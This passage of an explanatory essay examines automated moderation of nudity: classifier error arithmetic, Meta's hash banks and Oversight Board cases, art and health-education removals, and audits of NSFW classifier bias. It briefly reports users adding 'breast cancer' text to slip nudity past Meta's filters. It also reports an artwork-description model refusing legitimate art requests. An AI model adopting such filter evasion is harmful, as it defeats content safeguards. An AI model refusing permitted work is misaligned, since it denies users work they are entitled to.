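The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that the classifier flags, here 7,000 out of 990,000, or about 0.7%. The classifier's accuracy is 99.25%, but 7,000 of the 16,500 images it removes, or about 42%, are legitimate. The false positive rate is low because the 990,000 acceptable images include 970,000 pictures of things such as dogs and dinners, which the classifier was unlikely to confuse with pornography. For a museum account, the chance that the classifier removes any given nude is 35%.

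The share of wrong removals also depends on how common violations are. If only 5,000 images broke the rule and everything else stayed the same, the classifier would catch 4,750 violations and still remove 7,000 legitimate nudes. Nearly 60% of its removals would be wrong, even though its error rates would be the same.

Meta's figures show a similar gap between the share of removals that are wrong and the share of all posts that are wrongly removed. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of its removals was wrong, but Meta estimated that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 items posted. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026.

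A 91% average is compatible with results as bad as those in the example. If nudity accounted for a tenth of all removals and 42% of those were wrong, an error rate of about 5% on the other removals would still produce a 91% average. The same report credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity violations on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The combined precision figures can't show whether more legitimate nudes were also removed.

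Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel samples of the posts Meta has acted on, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. This catches careless decisions. When the picture alone could support more than one verdict, relabelling works only if reviewers can see the whole post, because several people looking at the same picture without its context are likely to repeat the same mistake.

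### One verdict for every copy

Hash matching has the same limit as an image-only classifier, because software computes the hash from the picture alone. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that perceptual hashing works from a reduced version of the image, so the hash holds less information than the picture. Perceptual hashing tolerates minor edits, which helps to catch altered copies, but adding a small line of text that identifies the picture as teaching material might also leave the hash unchanged. The paper recommends that people review possible matches, partly because different images can produce the same hash.

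Matching can produce more errors than the best single verdict, even when the original reviewer was right. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges one of the 1,000 posts, chosen at random, in its context, and the platform applies that verdict to the rest. If the post was a violation, which has a 30% chance, the platform wrongly removes about 700 posts. If it was acceptable, which has a 70% chance, the platform misses about 300 violations. The average is about 420 errors, compared with 300 for allowing every copy. In practice, posts that look harmful are more likely to be reviewed, so removal is probably more likely than in this example.

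The Colombian police cartoon that Meta wrongly added to an image bank shows how far the effects of one bad entry can spread. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the drawing imitated the crest of the national police, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". It went into a bank meant for criminal organizations, even though Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before adding an image. The comment that led to the case was removed although it had been viewed only three times and nobody had reported it. When its author appealed, Meta kept it down but cited a different rule.

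The 215 appeals, 210 of them successful, cover only some of the removals, and Meta barred the Board from publishing the total. The appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but a month later the company still hadn't reviewed the image and removed it from the bank. The cartoon broke no rule in any of these posts, so removing it was a mistake regardless of each post's purpose. CDT (2022), an American digital-rights group, noted in a public comment on the case that Meta also takes part in a hash database run by an industry forum against terrorism. It was unclear whether Meta's own bank used those hashes, but where companies share hashes, one company's mistake could affect posts on another's platform.

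Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some Meta teams were expected to adopt. The breaker pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review it again. If they find the image acceptable, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that the figures could confuse people without enough context.

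The circuit breaker is a good remedy for the cartoon, which was acceptable everywhere. Moving the image with p = 0.3 from a removal bank to an ignore bank would replace 700 wrongful removals with 300 misses. A bank that adds warning screens has the same weakness. After restoring the Al-Shifa video, Meta banked a copy so that identical videos would stay up behind a warning screen for adults, but it couldn't tell from a match alone whether a later user was condemning the deaths or celebrating them.

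Meta ran into this limit when it changed a rule that had applied regardless of a post's purpose. After the attack of October 7, 2023, it banned footage showing identifiable victims at the moment of the attack, even in posts that condemned it. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerns a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. A user posted it about a week after the attack with a caption urging people to understand the horror. Meta's systems removed the post, correctly under the rule at the time, because the video matched a copy in a media-matching bank.

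By then, hostages' families were sharing such videos to raise awareness, and news organizations were using them too. Meta made an exception for kidnapping footage in posts that condemned the attack, raised awareness, reported news or called for the hostages' release. A fingerprint can't show why someone posted a video, so the exception depended on having enough reviewers. Around October 20, Meta applied the exception only to accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. On November 16, it extended the exception to everyone, but only for content posted after that date. The Board accepted the original ban but found that Meta should have moved faster.

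## How are nude artworks judged?

With the kidnapping videos, Meta needed reviewers to work out why somebody had posted them. With nude art it mostly avoids the question of purpose, because its rule depends on how the artist made the picture. Meta separates "real world art", such as photographs of paintings and sculptures, from photographs of people and from all digital imagery. These are the usual verdicts on an ordinary post with no medical, protest or other special context:

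| Post | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a nude person, with genitals or female nipples visible | Remove |
| Digital drawing or AI-generated image of the same pose | Remove, even if it looks nothing like a photograph |
| Photograph of a nude painting or sculpture, with the nudity as its focus | Show to adults only, with a label |
| Photograph of a painting of sexual activity | Show to adults only |

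A photograph of a charcoal nude can stay visible to adults, but the same figure drawn on a tablet can't. The written rule has no exception for art photography.

Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default to keep out non-consensual and underage material. A nude photograph shows a real person, and a platform can rarely check whether that person agreed to its publication. That is a decent reason to treat photographs more strictly than oil paintings. It also applies to AI-generated images, which can convincingly show a real person, but it is a weak reason to restrict a digital drawing that resembles nobody. Treating photographs more strictly is also practical, because software and reviewers can often identify the medium from the picture itself, though they have more trouble with paintings that look like photographs.

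Museums that advertise must also follow Meta's stricter advertising rule. The introduction to the rule mentions exceptions for art, but the detailed list has none. A museum could therefore be allowed to post a nude by the Austrian painter Egon Schiele for its adult followers but not to use it in an ad.

### Courbet, the Venus and Vienna

Three disputes come up often in writing about art censorship on social media. The evidence that they arose because algorithms can't recognise art is weaker than many accounts suggest.

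Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (*The Origin of the World*, 1866), which hangs in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris, is a close-up of a woman's genitals and torso. Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a French teacher, posted a photograph of it on Facebook on 27 February 2011, and Facebook deactivated his account within hours. He sued that October. Facebook argued that only Californian courts could hear the case, but a French judge disagreed in 2015, and so did the Cour d'appel de Paris (2016).

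The judgment of 15 March 2018 was narrower than many reports suggested. The law firm CMS's *L'Origine du monde et le devenir de l'art sur un réseau social* quotes the court's finding that the evidence did not prove Facebook had closed the account because of the painting. The court faulted the company for closing the account without giving reasonable notice or reasons. It awarded Durand-Baïssas none of the €20,000 he wanted, partly because he had opened a new account the same day. He reposted the painting there, and it stayed up.

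Facebook said he had broken its terms by using a pseudonym, according to Artnet News' *After an Eight-Year Legal Battle, Facebook Ends Its Dispute*. He planned to appeal, but in August *Long-running Facebook battle over censored Courbet painting gets happy ending* (Harris, 2019) reported that the two sides had settled, both agreeing to give money to a street-art association. No court decided whether a social network may remove a work of art, and nobody established whether software had played any part.

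The Venus of Willendorf is a limestone figure of a naked woman, about 11 centimetres tall and more than 25,000 years old. In late December 2017, Laura Ghianda, an Italian activist, posted a picture of it on Facebook, which removed the picture and rejected her appeals. Hyperallergic's *Facebook Censored a Stone Age Nude Sculpture, Venus of Willendorf* reports that three more pictures of the figure that Ghianda posted afterwards stayed up, and that the Vienna museum that owns it said Facebook had never deleted any of the museum's posts. Later accounts tend to omit these two details.

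Facebook apologised in March 2018. A spokesperson said that the advertising rules had an exception for statues and that the company should have approved the "ad", although Ghianda had apparently made an ordinary post. Either way, the rule allowed the picture, and Facebook didn't say in its apology whether a reviewer or a program had misapplied it.

Accounts differ on when Facebook began to allow nude paintings and sculptures. Hannah Tager's *From "The Origin of the World" to #SendNudes* (Center for Art Law, 2019) and *Censored, from the Archives*, a timeline by the campaign group Don't Delete Art, both date the change to 2018 and attribute it to the Courbet case. But the Hyperallergic article, published before the Paris judgment, already dated the exception to 2015. The earlier date is therefore more likely, in which case the removal of the Venus contradicted a published rule.

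In September 2021 the Vienna Tourist Board opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, to show nudes from the city's museums. Surface's *Should Artists Facing Censorship Head to OnlyFans?* describes the incidents that led to this. TikTok had suspended the Albertina museum's account over photographs by Nobuyoshi Araki that showed a partly hidden breast. Instagram had rejected a video for the Leopold Museum's twentieth anniversary as "potentially pornographic" because it included Koloman Moser's painting of two lovers embracing.

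These two incidents probably had different causes. TikTok banned nudity at the time and said only that it might make exceptions for artistic content, so the suspension may have followed its rule. Instagram's rule allowed nude paintings in ordinary posts, so the rejection of Moser's lovers looks like an error, unless the museum submitted the video as an advertisement.

Most of what is known about the incidents comes from the museums and the tourist board, which was running a publicity campaign. The board's spokesperson, Helena Hartlauer, acknowledged in New England Public Media's *Vienna museums' social media posts got rejected for nudity* (2021) that the city could promote itself without these images. The account had about 300 subscribers at the time. The board told the website Jing Daily Culture that Facebook and Instagram allowed two posts about the campaign only after the board had explained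 the art behind them. The pictures stayed the same, so the explanation seems to have changed the verdict.

In April 2019 Instagram closed the account of the American painter Betty Tompkins after she posted a photograph of one of her paintings. The painting shows sexual intercourse and belongs to the Centre Pompidou. Instagram restored the account after complaints but gave no explanation. Its guidelines then allowed nudity in paintings but didn't clearly cover painted sex, so a reviewer could have justified either keeping or removing the photograph. Today's rule would limit it to adults.

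In 2021 Instagram removed the poster for Pedro Almodóvar's film *Madres paralelas*, which shows a lactating nipple designed to look like a crying eye. The removal probably followed the rule as written. After protests the company restored the poster, citing its "clear artistic context". Don't Delete Art complains that Instagram seems to make this exception for photographic work only when the work is well known. If so, an unknown photographer with the same purpose would not benefit, which is also the weakness of Judge Palmieri's trust in recognized institutions.

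### The 143 removed artworks

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often the classifiers of the time flagged art, which a handful of famous cases can't show. The group Don't Delete Art gave them 143 images of contemporary art, by almost 80 artists, that platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. (The artist Emma Shapiro, whose complaint is covered in a later section, is one of the group's activists.) The team added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 recent pornographic images from Reddit.

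They ran three public classifiers that label a whole picture safe or unsafe. One was a version of NudeNet that gives a single label instead of drawing boxes. The others were OpenNSFW2, based on a Yahoo model, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. NSFW stands for "not safe for work".

| Share of images flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks that platforms had removed | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
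| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornographic images | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was less likely to flag nudity of any kind. The other two classifiers caught almost the same share of pornography, yet OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many WikiArt nudes as the other. Much of OpenNSFW2's error on those paintings was therefore avoidable, even for a program that uses only the image.

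The classifiers often disagreed. All three flagged only 5 of the 143 removed artworks, and all three passed 55. The bodies in the five tended to be in the middle of the picture, with fewer other things around them than in the 55, but the five were no more explicit.

Older paintings were generally flagged more often. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of the female nudes from before 1800 and 21% of those from 2000 onwards. NudeNet's flagging rate for female nudes was highest for works from 1800 to 1850, at 13%. Painters in those centuries usually tried to make flesh look lifelike, which might explain the pattern, though the study didn't test this.

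Flagging rates also differed between artists. All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt images. These included 11 of the collection's 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of its 54 works by Amedeo Modigliani, whose nudes have long, simplified bodies. Riccio and colleagues take this as evidence that some styles are more likely to be censored than others. That seems plausible, although the two painters also differ in the poses and settings they choose.

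### What retraining and CLIP changed

The team next tried to teach the classifiers about art by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on WikiArt nudes labelled safe and Reddit pornography labelled unsafe. All three classifiers were then right more than 95% of the time on images of both kinds that the team had kept out of training.

Fine-tuning did not consistently improve results on the removed artworks. NudeNet judged 64% of them safe, about the same as before. The share judged safe rose from 52% to 58% for OpenNSFW2 and fell from 78.5% to 58% for Private Detector. Riccio and colleagues conclude that visual information might not be enough to tell these works from pornography.

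The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the classifier could have done very well in training just by learning to distinguish paintings from photographs. WikiArt consists largely of paintings, and the pornography came from Reddit, where people mostly post photographs. About two-thirds of the removed artworks were photographs or photorealistic drawings, which a classifier relying on this shortcut would be especially likely to get wrong. Adding artistic photographs to the training set might have helped.

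The third experiment used CLIP, a model that converts a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, 640 in the version used here. CLIP is trained to make the two lists similar when the picture and the phrase belong together. Riccio and colleagues wrote five phrases for art, including "Fine Art Nudity" and "Nude Portraiture", and five for pornography, including "Obscene Nudity". They measured each picture's similarity to each phrase, then classified the picture as art or pornography by a weighted vote in which more similar phrases counted for more.

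With all ten phrases, this method classified 84.7% of the removed artworks and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes as safe, and it caught 82.8% of the pornography. It beat Private Detector on all three collections. It passed many more of the removed artworks than NudeNet did, but missed 17% of the pornography, compared with NudeNet's 4%. Raising NudeNet's threshold would also have let through more art and more pornography. The study reports only one setting for each of the original classifiers, so we can't tell from it how much better CLIP is than NudeNet with a different threshold.

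None of the pornography that CLIP missed showed intercourse. Most of it showed women in refined poses and careful lighting. CLIP seems to have classified pictures by how artistic they looked, and pornographers can imitate that look.

Riccio and colleagues describe the method as multimodal because it combines images with text, but they used the same ten phrases for every picture, and the phrases contained no facts about who had posted it or why. CLIP therefore still worked as an image-only classifier, with the same lowest possible error as the others. The experiment does show that a model with a richer representation of what art looks like can get closer to that limit.

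### What counts as an error?

The study counts every artwork as safe, so any flag on one is a false positive. Some works may be both art and pornography, as Hans Maes argues, but platform rules are a bigger problem for this labelling. At least 80 of the 143 images had been on Instagram, which banned nude photographs whatever their artistic merit, and most of the images were photographs or looked like them. A classifier that flagged a nude photograph was therefore right by Instagram's standard. The false positive rates of 21.5% to 47.9% measure how often the classifiers flagged art that the researchers thought should stay up, not how often a platform's software misapplies the platform's own rule.

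The three classifiers are also only stand-ins for the private systems that platforms use. Platforms had removed all 143 works, yet each classifier passed more than half of them. The researchers suggest that the platforms may have stricter models or special policies on art, or that classifiers have improved since the removals. Human reviewers may also have made some of the decisions.

Artists gave the 143 works to a campaign group because a platform had taken them down, so the works can't be used to estimate what share of the art on Instagram gets flagged. The WikiArt figures may be biased in the other direction, because some of those pictures are famous enough that the classifiers may have been trained on them.

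### Are classifiers harsher on women?

NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones. Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%, and OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of both. Two of the three classifiers flagged female nudes more often, though by only about three percentage points.

A much larger gap appeared in a test on ordinary photographs. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three other classifiers on more than 22,000 pictures of people from two standard research collections, treating all the pictures as safe. The worst, a classifier built on CLIP, flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men in one collection, and 5.1% and 0.8% in the other. The other two classifiers had smaller gaps, and one of them flagged women and men at almost the same rate in the second collection.

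To find out what triggered the flags, the team hid random parts of a picture and checked how the score changed. The CLIP-based classifier relied heavily on faces, especially women's. In one picture, its score depended mainly on a woman's face, although a much more exposed man stood beside her. Another classifier flagged sausages and doughnuts.

The audit didn't match the pictures of women and men by clothing or pose, so some of the 18-point gap could reflect what people were wearing. The collection with the larger gap came from a looser web search and may have contained more suggestive pictures. Still, Leu and colleagues looked through the wrongly flagged pictures of women and found that most showed them playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. The same classifier also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people (8.4% against 1.9%), but the collection had about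 eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people.

Newer models differ in which sex they treat more strictly. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared classifiers of this older kind with vision-language models, using pictures from the collection in which Leu and colleagues had found the larger gap. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed more pictures of women. Models that reason before answering were not consistently less biased. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model is fair, or know in advance which sex it will disadvantage.

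None of these photographs was chosen as art, so the rates don't apply directly to painted or photographed nudes. For art on Instagram and Facebook, some of the difference between women and men comes from Meta's ban on photographed nipples, which applies only to women, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would remove more photographs of women.

### Newer tests

Recent benchmarks differ on the correct label for art. In the Bluesky test described earlier, Majumdar and colleagues used a policy that gives non-sexual nudity a "nudity" label even if it is artistic. A model that recognises a museum painting and leaves it unlabelled is wrong under that policy. Viewers can see from the label what to expect, without the painting being called pornographic.

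*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) instead tests whether models can judge images under different policies. Its nudity policies include one for a family-safe service, one for medical and educational reference and one for a museum's digital archive. Some of these policies can exempt an otherwise banned image because of its "artistic context". The benchmark defines this as the image being "a recognized work of art", and its examples include high-art photography, which Meta's rule leaves out.

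That definition works well for an established artist like Courbet but badly for one who has not yet exhibited. Tager suggests a remedy based on a 1990 prosecution in Cincinnati over photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe. The museum that showed them argued that the court should consider his whole career, not a single image, and it won. A platform could likewise look at an artist's entire account before removing a picture. This would give the system information about the person posting, which the CLIP experiment did not do, but it would help least with new accounts.

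Current models can also fail even when a request is clearly about art. *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) tested a system that writes first-person descriptions of artworks. It reports that the model sometimes apologised and refused, and that its safety filter did not take account of the artistic and historical purpose. These were requests for text, so the refusals are weak evidence of how often a moderation system would remove a picture. No one seems to have repeated the test on the 143 removed works with the vision-language models of 2026, giving each model the artist's caption and account as well as the image. Such a test would show much more directly whether context helps.

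### What artists lose

Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024), in *Exposed or Erased*, interviewed 14 visual artists who had been censored online. The artists said censorship had harmed them professionally, financially and emotionally, and had affected their art. They wanted platforms to treat art as a special case, give clearer reasons for decisions and offer better ways to challenge them. Because the researchers chose artists who had already been censored, the interviews don't show how common this harm is.

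The Canadian painter Kit King told Tager that Facebook and Instagram removed every post promoting one of King's solo shows and temporarily banned the account. The rules allowed King's large, hyperrealistic oil paintings, and King sometimes covered the nudity with black bars anyway. King said nobody came to the show, which had taken eight months of work and thousands of dollars in shipping.

Platforms can reduce an artist's audience without removing any posts. Instagram told Leah Schrager, who uses AI to make dreamlike and often only vaguely bodily images, that her work broke its guidelines for recommended content. Hyperallergic's *Meta's Anti-Nudity Algorithms Go After AI Artists* reports that she could accept being less visible or delete the work.

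## How are medical and health-education images judged?

Health pictures are a clearer test of enforcement than the removed artworks, many of which broke Instagram's rule as written. In 2020, Meta's software removed a breast cancer post that showed bare breasts, even though the company's written rule already allowed them in such posts. Meta later agreed that the removal was a mistake.

### The Pink October post

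In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for Pink October, an international breast cancer campaign. It combined eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. The picture had a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer, and the post had no caption. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a nudity classifier found and removed the post without human involvement.

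The user appealed to Facebook (now Meta) and then to the Board, which took the case on 1 December. Facebook restored the post within days and asked the Board to drop the case because no one disagreed about the outcome any longer. The Board refused. Pink October had ended before the post was restored, and Facebook had learned of its error only through the Board. On 28 January 2021, the Board overturned the original removal.

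Facebook's Community Standards, which also applied to Instagram, allowed nipples to be shown in several situations, including breast cancer awareness. Instagram's own shorter guidelines mentioned only breastfeeding and mastectomy scars, and the removal notice cited those guidelines. A user who looked them up could easily have concluded that the removal was correct.

The Board recommended that Facebook get better at detecting text on images, tell users when software made a decision, and let them appeal automated nudity removals to a person. It also asked Facebook to clarify its guidelines, regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals, and publish how many automated removals human reviewers reversed.

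The post had no caption, so the overlaid text was the only explicit statement of the picture's purpose. The Board concluded that the software had failed to recognise "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta denied this in its reply, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said that its models do take overlaid text into account, but had few examples to learn from because Instagram had far fewer breast cancer posts than nudity violations. It also said that it couldn't ignore every post containing the words, because people were adding "breast cancer" to other nudity to get it past the software.

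The words "breast cancer" become weak evidence of what a post is about if people falsely add them to even a small share of other posts. Suppose 10,000 posts show a bare breast and 100 of them are about breast cancer, 90 of which use the words. If people add the words to just 2% of the other 9,900 posts, that makes 198, and fewer than a third of the posts that mention breast cancer are actually about it. There could then be good reason to give the words little weight, even if the software reads them perfectly. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the software misread the Brazilian post or read it correctly and gave the words too little weight.

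Sending doubtful posts to a person is a sensible response, and Meta began to do more of it. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes improved text detection that Instagram introduced in July 2021. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, it helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts, about 80 a day, that the software would previously have removed. The figure doesn't show how many of these posts stayed up, and some may have been the kind of evasion Meta had described.

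Meta also rewrote Instagram's guidelines to allow nipples in pictures of breastfeeding, birth and the moments after it, protest, and health-related situations, with breast cancer awareness as a named example.

The same kind of mistake happened again in 2023, when Meta applied its nudity rule and removed an animated video that a user in Spain had posted on Facebook in April 2014. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* describes the case. The video showed a bare breast, explained how to check for cancer each month and told viewers when to see a doctor. Fewer than 500 people had viewed it. The user said that nothing would have happened if the breasts had been male. Meta restored the video after the Board asked about it, but the Board couldn't establish why Meta had removed it after so long.

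Meta describes the 2021 improvement as a change to Instagram, and this video was on Facebook, so it doesn't prove that the improvement had failed. But by then Meta had declined to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals. It told the Board that it already did the audits the Board wanted, but published nothing to demonstrate this. In 2025 the Board published another decision on the subject, *Breast Cancer Awareness Content*.

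### Clinical photographs in commercial classifiers

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell image classifiers that other companies can use for moderation. Two Guardian journalists ran hundreds of photographs through these tools, including pictures of men and women in underwear, people exercising, and medical tests with partial nudity. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism and was the newspaper's partner, republished the results in *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). The journalists were testing Microsoft's tool by mid-2021, so the scores are several years old.

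One photograph, from the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to carry out a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible rating for "raciness" (sexual suggestiveness). Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Google's tool also rated a picture of a pregnant belly very likely to be racy, and Microsoft's classified it as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

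Amazon's label, "explicit nudity", is the easiest of these to defend because it can accurately describe a breast examination, and a platform can then apply a medical exception. Amazon said that its tool only labels what it detects and that people should decide whether the picture is appropriate. "Explicitly sexual" is harder to defend because it implies a sexual purpose, which this photograph did not have.

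Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, also tested Microsoft's tool on himself. He got a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%, and when someone held the bra beside him, it was 99%. His body was the same throughout, so the tool was apparently reacting to the bra.

The Guardian published examples but no overall error rates, so its test can't show how often the tools misjudged clinical pictures. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. The journalists also posted two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the one of women got eight views and the one of men got 655. This fits their suspicion that LinkedIn suppressed the photograph of women, but a single pair of posts is weak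 evidence, and they didn't establish which classifier LinkedIn used.

*PolicyShiftGuard* includes a newer test of how models handle medical nudity. Its medical policy allows exposed genitals and nipples only in a medical or educational picture, such as an anatomical chart. On the half of the benchmark that contains this policy, people gave the right verdict 90% of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 78%, and the guard model ShieldGemma 2 50%, which is no better than guessing. Only 66 of the 1,000 questions in that half concern nudity, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models judge clinical photographs.

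The benchmark's policy for ordinary social media contradicts itself on medical images that show nipples. Its list of allowed content includes medical and educational content, but its list of banned content exempts exposed nipples only in art, sport or cultural customs. The formula that generates the correct answers follows the list of banned content, so the benchmark would count a model as wrong for allowing the National Cancer Institute's photograph, even though the other list permits it.

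### A photograph for the doctor

The Brazilian user lost a month of campaigning because of a wrongful removal, and similar mistakes led to police investigations of two American fathers. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes one of them, Mark, who lives in San Francisco and gave only his first name. One Friday night in February 2021, he noticed that his son's penis was swollen and photographed it to track the problem. A nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation the next morning, and Mark's wife sent some through the health provider's messaging system. Mark's phone also automatically backed up the photographs to Google.

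Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his emails, contacts and family photographs, and also his phone number, because Google supplied his phone service. Without the number or the email address, he couldn't receive security codes for his other accounts.

Four separate decisions followed from the same photographs, and they rested on different information.

| Who decided | What they had | Decision |
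|---|---|---|
| Google's classifier | The photographs | Flagged them as possible child sexual abuse |
| Google's human reviewer | The photographs | Apparently confirmed that they met the legal definition |
| San Francisco police | Search warrants for everything in the account | No crime had occurred |
| Google, on appeal | Mark's explanation, then the police report | Kept the account closed |

The reviewer's decision is inferred from Google's usual procedure, in which a person checks a flagged image before the company reports it. By law, Google must report what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which alerts the authorities. In 2021 the centre said it had alerted them to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. That total included Mark's son and the son of Cassio, a father in Houston. Google had flagged the photographs Cassio took for a paediatrician a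 day after it flagged Mark's.

The human reviewer didn't correct the classifier, probably because the reviewer was judging the same picture. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the company had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers could recognise conditions parents might photograph. She said the reviewers saw no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. But Mark had photographed a swelling, which a stranger to the child could easily miss. The useful evidence was outside the picture. The police quickly cleared Cassio after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician.

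Lilley gave a second reason for keeping Mark's account closed. When Google searched the account, reviewers found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer watch it, but thought it probably showed a morning with his wife and son. The video was unrelated to the medical photographs, and Google would not have searched the account without the original flag.

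Companies treat a miss as exceptionally serious here because an undetected picture may show a child who is still being abused. Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified. In 2018 Google developed a classifier that could recognise new ones, which gives investigators a chance to find victims they don't know about. Under the threshold formula given earlier, a company that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act on any picture with more than a 1% chance of showing abuse, although about 99 out of 100 pictures just above that threshold would be innocent.

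That is a good reason to have a person look at the picture, but a much weaker reason to close an account permanently, which harms an innocent user far more than a second look does. Abuse was also much less likely after the police had investigated Mark and found no crime than when the classifier flagged the picture. Google can have stricter rules than the criminal law, and it stood by both decisions in 2022. But Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, agreed with the police that medical images are not abuse material, because they are taken for nonsexual reasons.

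No one outside Google knows how often this happens. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, guessed in 2022 that there could be hundreds or thousands of similar cases. It cited a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, in which 75% had sent images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage. Those people may still have shared real abuse images, so the study doesn't measure classification mistakes. EFF also cited LinkedIn, which reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021. Manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases. This comes closer to measuring mistakes, but LinkedIn used hash matching, so its figures don't show the error rate of Google's classifier either.

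### Sex education, birth and breastfeeding

Campaign groups have gathered most of the recent evidence on health education. The Center for Intimacy Justice, an American advocacy group, surveyed 159 charities, businesses, sex educators and other creators for a report published in February 2025. The respondents served people in more than 180 countries, according to Femtech Insider. Thomas (2025), writing for EFF, reports that 63% of respondents had lost content on Meta's platforms and 55% on TikTok. Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content* reports from the same survey that Google had rejected advertisements from nearly 70% of respondents. The group also reported that the platforms allowed explicit images in posts and advertisements for men's sexual health products.

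These are percentages of organisations, not posts, so a charity that lost one picture out of 2,000 counts the same as one that lost everything. The survey covered advertisements and text as well as pictures, and organisations that had trouble with a platform probably had more reason to answer.

The British campaign CensHERship collected answers about social media censorship through an open online form titled *Have you experienced women's health and sexual wellbeing content being censored*. The campaign asked readers to pass the form on so that it could gather as many examples as possible. In Quinn's *Big Tech Called Out Over Women's Health Censorship*, campaigners say that 95% of women's health creators face censorship, but a form that sought out examples of censorship can't support a claim about women's health creators in general.

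The survey is more informative about its respondents' experiences. Ninety per cent reported suppression on Instagram, 52% on Facebook, 32% on TikTok and 15% on YouTube, though Instagram's figure may be higher because more of them used it. Over half now censor their own posts. Hybrid's *Why the Government needs to address censorship of women’s health* reports that 38% had experienced ten or more incidents in the previous year. Although the respondents were volunteers, this suggests a recurring problem for some accounts.

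Unlike the surveys, EFF compared removed posts with the platforms' rules. Pinsof (2025) describes nearly 100 abortion-related removals that individuals, clinics and researchers had submitted since the start of that year. EFF found that almost none of the posts had broken a stated rule. Because people chose to submit these posts, the result can't show what share of all such removals is wrong. At least some were text posts, so the removals aren't direct evidence about image classifiers.

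The Dutch artist Sam Atalanta draws colourful, cartoon-like vulvas to show how much normal bodies vary, and Britain's National Health Service has used the drawings for teaching. The Fuller Project's *These creators help millions of people talk about bodies, sex and sexuality* reports that Instagram suspended Atalanta's account, The Vulva Gallery, which had about 730,000 followers. The article says the drawings clearly fall under Meta's exceptions for art and education, which is probably too confident. Meta's current art exception leaves out digital drawings, and its detailed list of exceptions doesn't specifically mention teaching, so a better rule might have helped Atalanta as much as a better classifier.

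Leeza Mangaldas, an Indian sex educator with 1.2 million followers, told the same outlet that Instagram had begun to flag anatomical diagrams and even vegetables she used to represent genitals. She blamed AI for making the moderation faster and broader. Her experience is consistent with a classifier that has learned to look for suggestive shapes, but she couldn't see which system made each decision.

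The evidence on birth and breastfeeding images is mostly anecdotal. Bec Wood, an Australian who photographs pregnancy and breastfeeding, depended on Instagram for all her business. The platform removed some of her pictures and kept others out of the section where new customers might find them. She told the Guardian that her worst year was 2022, the year after Instagram clarified its exceptions. She had started to hide nipples in her photographs because she feared losing her account, so Instagram's enforcement was suppressing pictures that its guidelines allowed.

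*Posting With Purpose*, a guide to Instagram for plastic surgeons, notes that many surgeons similarly photograph patients in underwear or branded garments to reduce the risk of removal. Such photos may be adequate for showing a slimmer waist, but they are of little use for teaching breast reconstruction. In one case cited by CensHERship, Meta blocked content from a tattooist who recreates nipples after mastectomies.

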